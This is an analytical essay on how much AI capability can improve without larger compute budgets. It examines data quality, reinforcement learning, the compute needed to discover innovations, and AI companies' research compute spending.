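The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues did not cover better data or reinforcement learning, a phase after pre-training in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. Neither necessarily needs a larger pre-training run. If they bring large gains, AI could keep improving for some time on constant training budgets.

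### Seven recipes crossed with seven datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 separated the effects of data and model recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one published recipe and one public dataset, then trained models using combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains documents from across the web that a trained classifier selected as likely to improve a model.

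The researchers used the same tokeniser throughout and trained models on budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, looking for the best balance between model size and number of tokens at each budget. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They then took the old method's score at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the new method matched it.

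| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Model recipe only | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x |

At 1.57x a year, effective compute doubles about every 18 months even if training runs stay the same size. This is slower than the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, but unlike their estimate, it directly measures progress at a constant budget.

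Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44x, well above the 15x for both together. The researchers nevertheless describe them as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variance in scores at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. These results can both be true, because effects that add in scores multiply in compute savings only if each doubling of compute raises the score by the same amount. The 88% comes from a single training run for each combination, so some of the remaining 12% is noise.

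The implications of these numbers for frontier models are less clear. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, less than OpenWebText contains, so the experiment measured the benefit of better text but little of the benefit of more text. A developer who needs trillions of tokens would have to repeat OpenWebText hundreds of times. On the other hand, small models have little spare capacity and probably gain more from careful selection than large ones do.

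The measured benefit of a dataset also depends on the tests used. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, performed much worse as training data than the older OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that such material helps little with easy questions about English web prose, and they expect quite different data to do well on tests of programming or problem-solving.

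The researchers also warn against concluding that work on recipes was unimportant. They think it mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and saving memory and time. Little of this is visible in a small model. The experiment also leaves out better tokenisers and methods that only make inference more efficient, and the researchers did only limited tuning of the training settings, which makes the 3.7x less certain than its error bars indicate. The figure may still be a fair guide for a developer whose runs stay at 10¹⁹ FLOP, since that developer has no use for methods that enable larger runs.

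### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Beren Millidge, who writes from experience in the field, had already proposed an experiment of this kind and bet that most of the gains would come from the datasets. He argues that much of the recent improvement came from training data, so forecasters should treat data as a separate factor.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, an Alibaba model family from 2025, which he compares with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have nearly identical architectures and training set-ups, yet Qwen3 performs so much better that matching it by training on more of Llama 2's data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. He attributes almost all the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset and its synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over successive generations, and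 argues that models do better on tests partly because their training increasingly resembles the tests.

He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as he can tell most of it came from large AI laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning. They also pay for copies of websites and software for models to practise in. This kind of improvement depends on human labour, and companies could buy more of that labour without adding chips.

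However, the Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate data quality. Training on a larger dataset takes more compute if the model's size stays the same, and producing the synthetic part requires running another model. Millidge also makes exceptions for reinforcement learning and "mid-training", a phase of more selective training after the bulk of pre-training. He counts both as major algorithmic advances, though ones that depend heavily on data.

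Better data also doesn't automatically explain why Ho and colleagues estimated a larger total gain than Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Both figures concern how well a model predicts text, and training on thousands of worked mathematics problems may greatly improve a model's test results while barely changing its loss on Wikipedia. In a discussion of Millidge's essay, a co-author of the Gundlach paper said that the team had never claimed that data must account for the difference, and that the relationship between loss and performance on tasks isn't well understood. So Millidge may be right about benchmarks even if data explains little of the historical progress in loss.

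### Filtering becomes less valuable as compute grows

Developers usually discard most of the web before training. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset, keeps about 1% of the text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. That leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, but a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. As budgets grow, a developer with a strict filter must repeat the same text more often.

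Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, some for many passes over the data, and measured the loss on three separate collections of cleaner text.

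Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on the lightly filtered ones, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner.

Mohri and colleagues also added deliberately bad data by shuffling the words in extra web documents and mixing these into the sample, in amounts up to eight times its size. This hurt small models, but their 330-million-parameter model, after enough training, did better with most of these mixtures than with the sample alone. This may be because even a shuffled document shows which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model can learn from this without confusing shuffled text with normal text.

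The required compute rises quickly with the size of the archive. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered dataset, but about ten passes over a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to an archive of 240 trillion tokens and predict that unfiltered text would perform better at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest pre-training runs. Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers, but both extrapolate from 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times larger. The experiments also covered only dense Transformers without later training phases.

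Filtering data still helps at ordinary training budgets. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 3 models of various sizes on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than those trained on a random selection. Choosing better text helped because the number of training tokens was limited.

The gain from filtering therefore shrinks as compute budgets grow, whereas the gain from Transformers increases. The 12x gain in the small-scale experiment probably overstates what the same filters would do at the frontier. For someone whose training runs can't grow, a good filter should keep its value. This result doesn't extend to every kind of better data, because a filter only removes text, while an expert's worked solution adds something that the archive may not contain.

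### What reasoning training added

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model". OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the intermediate steps that o1 writes before its answer. Developers train such models mostly on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models by fitting a curve that relates pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models. They assumed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. A similar comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models gave gains between 1x and 100x, so their central estimate is roughly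 10x. They think the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

Part of this gain comes from spending more compute at inference. Users can turn extended reasoning on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allowed Ho and Berg to separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer answers. The two contributed about equally, so each would be worth around 3x if the total is 10x. But extended reasoning made the model produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A company with fixed hardware that serves many users, or runs many AI researchers, could find that the gain doesn't justify the extra compute.

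The estimate also depends on guesses about which models share a base, and it covers only a few benchmarks that suit this kind of training. Ho and Berg examined a wider set of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of them. Models gained little at writing fiction or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

Reasoning models nevertheless seem to have sped up progress overall. The highest score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a similar speed-up on three measures but none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on such conditions, but it has only a year of earlier data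 for that test, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

The faster trend doesn't measure progress at constant compute, because developers were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning at the time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

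When reinforcement learning accounts for 3.75% of total training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only a third. Another tenfold increase more than triples the total. Scaling up reasoning training added little to total compute at first because developers had barely used it, and scaling the same method further can't repeat that advantage.

### Methods that raise the ceiling

Developers can also improve reinforcement learning itself. To compare methods, Khatri and colleagues fitted curves of the form

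R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems that a model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a model has made 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. More compute beyond that can add only the remaining 1%, unless a new method raises A.

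The researchers mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 held-back problems. Some changes, such as reducing the time that chips spent waiting for each other, mainly helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. Others, including a different loss function (the formula that turns successes and failures into updates), raised the ceiling.

The most striking change was using more precise numbers in the model's final layer, which raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This helped because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, and the mismatch disrupts learning.

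Compute-equivalent gain can't measure such an improvement, because if the old method levels off at 0.52, no amount of additional reinforcement learning will take it to 0.55. A change that requires almost no extra resources can then achieve what more compute couldn't, so it is a good example of progress that doesn't depend on growing hardware. However, the benefit depended on the rest of the method. In the final recipe, ScaleRL, going back to the less precise numbers made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix still helped a larger mixture-of-experts (MoE) model.

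Other improvements only help in longer training runs. When Khatri and colleagues allowed answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the model learned more slowly at first but later overtook the version with shorter answers. Using more problems per update (a larger batch) had the same effect. A developer with a small compute budget would reasonably reject both changes, because a short run would show only the slower learning.

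ScaleRL combines existing methods. The study that found the right combination used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), including 100,000 for the largest run.

### Why small models may gain little

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In the method that Khatri and colleagues used, the model answers each problem 16 times, and the updates depend on how each answer's score compares with the average for that problem. If all 16 answers fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 0.16%, and nearly all of the compute spent on that problem is wasted.

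Model size also seems to affect the ceiling. In the ScaleRL experiments, a much larger MoE model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That figure leaves out pre-training, so it doesn't show that the larger model used less compute overall. But it suggests that reinforcement learning gives better returns to developers who have already trained a stronger base model.

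Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with scale, for much the same reasons, but concedes that there is no conclusive evidence. Nobody has produced a curve for reinforcement learning like the one that compares LSTMs with Transformers. An experiment to produce one would be hard to design because the result also depends on all the earlier phases of training.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can also work on small models. Khatri and colleagues mention ProRL, a 2025 project that used 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to bring a model with only 1.5 billion parameters level with some larger models on certain benchmarks. The largest version of GPT-2 was about the same size, so the number of parameters can't be the only obstacle to useful reinforcement learning. A model must succeed often enough to start learning, and better pre-training data can help a small model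 do so. The minimum compute for useful reinforcement learning has therefore probably fallen over time, although it may still be substantial.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known frontier model to improve without a larger training run. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Continuing that trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model.

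Epoch illustrates the likely reason with rough costs. Suppose a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, the phases that follow. If new reasoning methods make post-training far more productive, the company might reach the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training. It would then make sense to improve post-training on a smaller model before paying for another huge run.

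GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The best models improved a great deal over that period, although the compute for their final training runs grew only modestly.

However, OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. This spending covers experiments as well as final training runs, and Epoch's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run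 was smaller.

A shortage of compute for experiments may also explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, experimental compute or data to do so while competitors were catching up. GPT-5 is good evidence that progress can continue under a cap on the size of training runs, but it provides very little evidence about progress with a constant stock of chips.

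The pause in scaling was also short. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be too large a share of the total to expand without raising the total substantially. A year later, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

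### Can developers run out of better data?

Most of the datasets in the September 2026 experiment are different selections from the same archive. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all the text available on the internet. Developers can't keep gaining twelvefold from better selection, because at some point they will have found the best text. Further progress would then depend on new material from experts, reinforcement learning or other models.

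Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow but not stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates without growth in hardware. It considers three kinds of shortage: too little data of a familiar kind, data that isn't good enough, and data that doesn't cover the necessary skills.

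On quantity, Forethought replies that software progress means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. The point about experiments is sound, but software progress doesn't always reduce the need for data. Chinchilla scaling, for example, saved compute by training smaller models on more data. If data is limited, developers may not be able to use every compute-saving method.

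Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers have improved their data mainly by extracting what people already know, through filtering, paid demonstrations and tasks based on existing software. Once models surpass the best human experts, there will be nothing left to extract. AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training on the result. Forethought thinks this is feasible because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Reinforcement learning already produces some data beyond the human level in this way.

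The third shortage would be of training material about new architectures. Current models learn about Transformers from millions of human explanations and code examples. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and models need far more examples than people do. Forethought calls the extra effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax". AI systems could write the missing material, or researchers could develop methods that learn from fewer examples.

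Forethought's argument that progress would still accelerate assumes that these obstacles slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If poor data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still speeds up. But if the delay doubled with each advance, the acceleration could disappear. This might happen if checking became much harder as tasks grew longer and more open-ended. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, but this judgement isn't based on measurements.

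On scale-dependent improvements, Forethought concedes that if algorithmic progress ran only half as fast at constant training compute, this could "very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". It classifies this slowdown as a compute bottleneck and so leaves it out of its conclusion about data.

Human experts can produce new training data without additional chips, but data beyond their level has to come from models that generate many attempts and check them. Producing better data this way is likely to take more inference compute, which on fixed hardware leaves less for training and experiments.

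## How much compute it takes to discover an improvement

Researchers developed many of the methods in today's language models with little compute, judging by the papers that introduced them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 such methods. But large AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on research compute, most of which doesn't go into the final training runs of released models.

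### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started with two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, because their developers described the training in detail. He read the reports on these models and their predecessors and listed the pre-training innovations that the developers had used or named as inspiration. This excluded often-cited ideas that never made it into these models.

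For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations and the hardware capacity. He calculated total operations by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper, including those trained only for comparison. Hardware capacity is the combined speed of the chips, in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). Some researchers gave him figures directly, but for some innovations he couldn't find enough information.

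"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its models. Each model trained on one machine with eight P100 chips, which had a combined capacity of 85 TFLOP/s. A single H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

FlashAttention, from 2022, is a faster way to calculate attention, the step in which a Transformer relates tokens to each other. It gives the same result as the ordinary calculation but uses less memory. Its developers used about 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and hardware equivalent to two or three H100s.

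The table converts some of Barnett's figures into money, assuming $2 an hour for an H100 that runs at a quarter of its peak speed.

| Innovation | Year | Total operations (FLOP) | Approximate cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $90 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,400 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | $870,000 |

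Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to discover. Eight of these are more efficient ways to perform the same mathematics. Their developers didn't need to train a model to the end, because the finished model would have been the same. A few training steps were enough to measure the speed.

Some of these innovations still required a lot of hardware. PTD-P, a method for dividing the training of one model among many chips, took a negligible number of operations in total. But it needed hardware capable of about 479,000 TFLOP/s, the most in the catalogue and roughly equivalent to 480 H100s. A researcher with a small cluster could have thought of the method but couldn't have tested it at that scale, even by running the cluster for longer.

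Among the other 27 innovations, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper hardware explains only part of the growth.

This increase may reflect access to more hardware rather than ideas becoming harder to find. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware tended to use more operations, and people with a large cluster may run large experiments simply because they can. The training compute of notable models grew faster than the compute used in these experiments, at about fourfold a year. If both trends are right, the experiments behind a typical published innovation have become smaller relative to the largest training runs.

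### How many innovations a compute cap would have excluded

Barnett also counted how many of these innovations would have exceeded various compute limits. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have excluded about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, most of the innovations that stay under the limit are older. If we take GPT-2's training compute as about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, Barnett's figures divide as follows.

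| Date of innovation | Number in the catalogue | Number under 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The cap would have excluded every innovation from 2024, so the claim that it would have allowed half of all innovations applies to the past decade as a whole and could be badly wrong for recent research. Barnett notes that if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s and about 10²⁴ FLOP (the FLOP figure leaves out innovations that need negligible operations). Those levels are 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, and he accepts that caps set there might slow progress.

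On the other hand, none of the researchers in the catalogued papers had a cap on compute. Researchers who had to save compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different kinds of ideas. The papers show how much compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed.

The result for eight H100s is less reliable. Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of the 15 innovations that used more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 12 have no hardware figure, so the hardware comparison mostly covers research that used less compute. Large experiments usually need many chips to finish in a reasonable time, so the true share that exceeded eight H100s is probably higher than half.

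But under a limit on hardware, people can still run experiments for longer. Eight H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed perform about 6 × 10²² operations in a year. That is more than the experiments behind 25 of the innovations took. Several of those 25 are methods for coordinating large clusters, which eight chips can't properly test, but for most other ideas, having few chips would delay the experiments without ruling them out.

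Barnett compares each cap with the total compute of all the experiments in a paper. A cap on the compute of a single run, as defined earlier, would have excluded fewer innovations, because a paper can reach 10²² FLOP with twenty runs of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP each.

### What the published figures leave out

The main omission is failed research. Researchers typically publish the experiments that support their method and leave out early attempts that didn't work. Their papers also don't cover other teams that spent months on ideas they never published. Barnett therefore describes his estimates as a lower bound on the compute that researchers actually used. He doesn't claim they are a lower bound on the compute required, since researchers could have used less.

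The estimates also mostly exclude later tests by other developers. The catalogue's two exceptions are both tests by DeepSeek. Researchers used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP in 2022 to introduce "fill-in-the-middle" training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage between two pieces of text. DeepSeek's test of the method in 2024 took 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. For multi-token prediction, the original work took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP and DeepSeek's version took 1.74 × 10²³. In both cases, DeepSeek used a similar amount of compute to the original researchers, even though the idea had already been published. How much of this testing a developer could safely skip depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models.

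Barnett counts only the compute used for the paper that introduced each innovation and leaves out the earlier research it built on. He also had no access to the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which often run the largest experiments.

The catalogue covers only pre-training. Barnett suggests that ideas for later training phases may have taken less compute to develop, because those phases themselves used much less, but he warns that this may change as developers expand reinforcement learning. It had probably begun to change by late 2025. The ScaleRL study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about as much chip time as the multi-token prediction experiments would take on H100s.

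### What companies spend on research compute

All the experiments in Barnett's catalogue together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the same assumptions as before, that much compute would cost a little over $3 million on H100s.

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only around $500 million of that went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion is more than a thousand times the estimated cost of the whole catalogue.

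The $5 billion is based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. The documents' figures for the last quarter were projections.

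For GPT-4.5, the most important of the final runs, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, so it's fairly safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere, though the exact share is uncertain.

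The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with the estimated cost of training the companies' published models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
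| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing its FLOP by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. Both the chips' efficiency and the price are uncertain. About 40% of the total for MiniMax comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but Denain and Wu say this is too low because they couldn't also remove the research that went into those models.

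Some of the remaining compute goes to generating synthetic data and training models that a company never releases. The figures therefore give an upper limit on the share that goes to trial runs, and nobody outside the companies knows how far below that limit the true share is.

A final run's share of spending also differs from its share of operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix errors, whereas companies try to keep them busy during a final run. If the rest of research and development uses chips half as efficiently as final runs do, a final run that takes 10% of the money accounts for 18% of the operations. For MiniMax, 22.6% of the money would correspond to 37% of the operations.

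Another widely used figure seems to contradict these estimates. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report by The Information that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside final training runs as on them. OpenAI probably counts much more than final runs as "training", which would explain the difference. Epoch AI says it combines the two categories because it isn't known how OpenAI distinguishes them. Whitfill and Wu apply the one-third ratio to four companies over as much as a decade, and describe this as a significant limitation of their work.

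Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax spends a higher share on final runs than OpenAI does, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three uncertain data points too few to settle the matter. Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis that both Chinese companies spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that learning from others doesn't remove most of the need for experiments.

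### Anthropic's 2026 filing

Anthropic published its IPO prospectus in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. The figure for the first half of 2025 was $1.20 billion, about half of a much smaller total.

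The filing doesn't separate experiments from final training runs. Anthropic says all its work shares a single pool of compute, and it doesn't disclose how it divides that pool. The 66% may also include a growing amount of inference compute, because Claude now does part of the company's research. The filing confirms that research and development takes most of the compute at another leading company, but we can't use it to check Epoch AI's 10% figure for OpenAI's final runs.

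Anthropic's spending then rose further. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the latest increase reflects higher prices, so the number of operations has probably grown more slowly than the spending. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has been buying compute under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year deals.

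These purchases show that Anthropic is short of compute. The company says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", but it is referring to customers who want more than it can supply. Customers and researchers use the same chips, so serving more customers can leave fewer for experiments. A shortage of experimental compute is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how much faster research would go without one.

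### Why cheap ideas add up to a large bill

A company can't know in advance which ideas will work, so it also spends compute testing the ones that don't. An idea that works in a small model usually has to pass tests at larger scale before the company risks an expensive final run on it.

Suppose a company starts with 5,000 ideas. At each stage, one idea in ten succeeds and goes on to a test that is ten times larger. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the compute adds up.

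| Stage | Ideas tested | FLOP per idea | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 5,000 | 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Medium trials | 500 | 10²² | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Large trials | 50 | 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Near-final trials | 5 | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The company uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments and finds at most five improvements. If its papers reported only the first trial of each improvement, a catalogue like Barnett's would record 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one four-thousandth of the total. The gap between $3 million and $4.5 billion is similar. The comparison is loose, though, because OpenAI's spending includes more than experiments and the catalogue includes some large tests.

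In this example, the large trials use as much compute in total as the small ones, though there are a hundred times fewer of them. If the company could predict the results of large trials from small ones, it could save up to three quarters of the total compute. If more ideas succeeded in the first stage, the total would rise unless the company became more selective about which ideas to test further.

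Improvements also affect each other, so a company has to test them together. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, several changes combined gave much less than their separate gains implied. Fifty changes form 1,225 pairs, and testing every pair at 10²³ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the compute used in all the trials in the table. Companies have to test bundles of changes instead, and if a bundle gives a smaller gain than expected, they need more runs to find out which change is responsible. Much of the compute in the ScaleRL study went into tests of this kind.

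Small gains are also hard to measure, because a change that makes training 10% more efficient may lower the reducible loss by only about 1%. Two runs of the same method can differ slightly, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order. Researchers may have to repeat a trial several times to tell a real gain of this size from luck, and halving the random error in an average takes four times as many runs.

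None of this makes the published figures wrong. If someone had told a researcher in 2016 exactly how to build a Transformer, showing that it worked would have taken very little compute. Discovery takes a lot of compute mostly because researchers don't know which ideas to try or how they will behave in a new model.

### What spending shares can show

Companies could move chips from experiments to final training runs, but they devote most of their research compute to other work. This suggests that they expect to gain more from that work than from a larger final run. Because they have billions of dollars at stake, their judgement is reasonable evidence that experiments matter a great deal compared with the size of the final run.

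The share of compute used for experiments doesn't show how much progress would slow if experimental compute fell. Suppose a company's progress is proportional to E^a · T^b, where E is experimental compute, T is the compute for final training runs, and a and b measure how strongly progress responds to each. For a given total, the company makes the most progress when E/T equals a/b. If a company that splits its compute this way uses nine times as much for experiments as for final runs, we can infer that a is nine times b, but not how large a is.

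With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, halving experimental compute would reduce progress by 46%. With a = 0.09 and b = 0.01, it would reduce progress by 6%. The company would divide its compute the same way in both cases.

A company may also run experiments for reasons other than finding better algorithms, such as avoiding a failed final run that would waste hundreds of millions of dollars, or releasing a model a few months before a competitor. With fixed hardware and less pressure to hurry, it might need fewer experiments.

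Researchers would learn more from data on what happened when a team's experimental compute changed while its staff stayed the same, but companies don't publish such data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the split of research spending among people, data, experimental compute and inference as one of the biggest unknowns that companies could help resolve. But that split alone wouldn't show how easily more or better researchers could make up for fewer experiments.

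The way AI companies do research now is also weak evidence of how researchers would work with a constant stock of chips, because the companies' compute has been growing so quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A company whose compute is growing that fast can run an experiment whenever thinking harder about the problem would take longer.

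## Whether small experiments predict what works at full size

AI companies save compute by testing most ideas on models much smaller than the ones they release. If results from small models reliably predicted which ideas work in large ones, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could keep testing thousands of ideas. Otherwise, every serious test would use a large part of the developer's compute.

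### How developers scale up an idea

Details differ between companies, but the usual procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers train one small model with the change and one without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the losses.
2. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes and adjust settings such as the learning rate for each size.
3. They fit a curve to each method's results, such as L(C) = A/C^α + E, where C is training compute and E is the irreducible loss.
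4. They extend both curves to the planned size of the final run and compare the predicted losses.
5. If the new method still has the lower loss, they test it in a larger run together with other promising changes. Only then do they use it in the final run.

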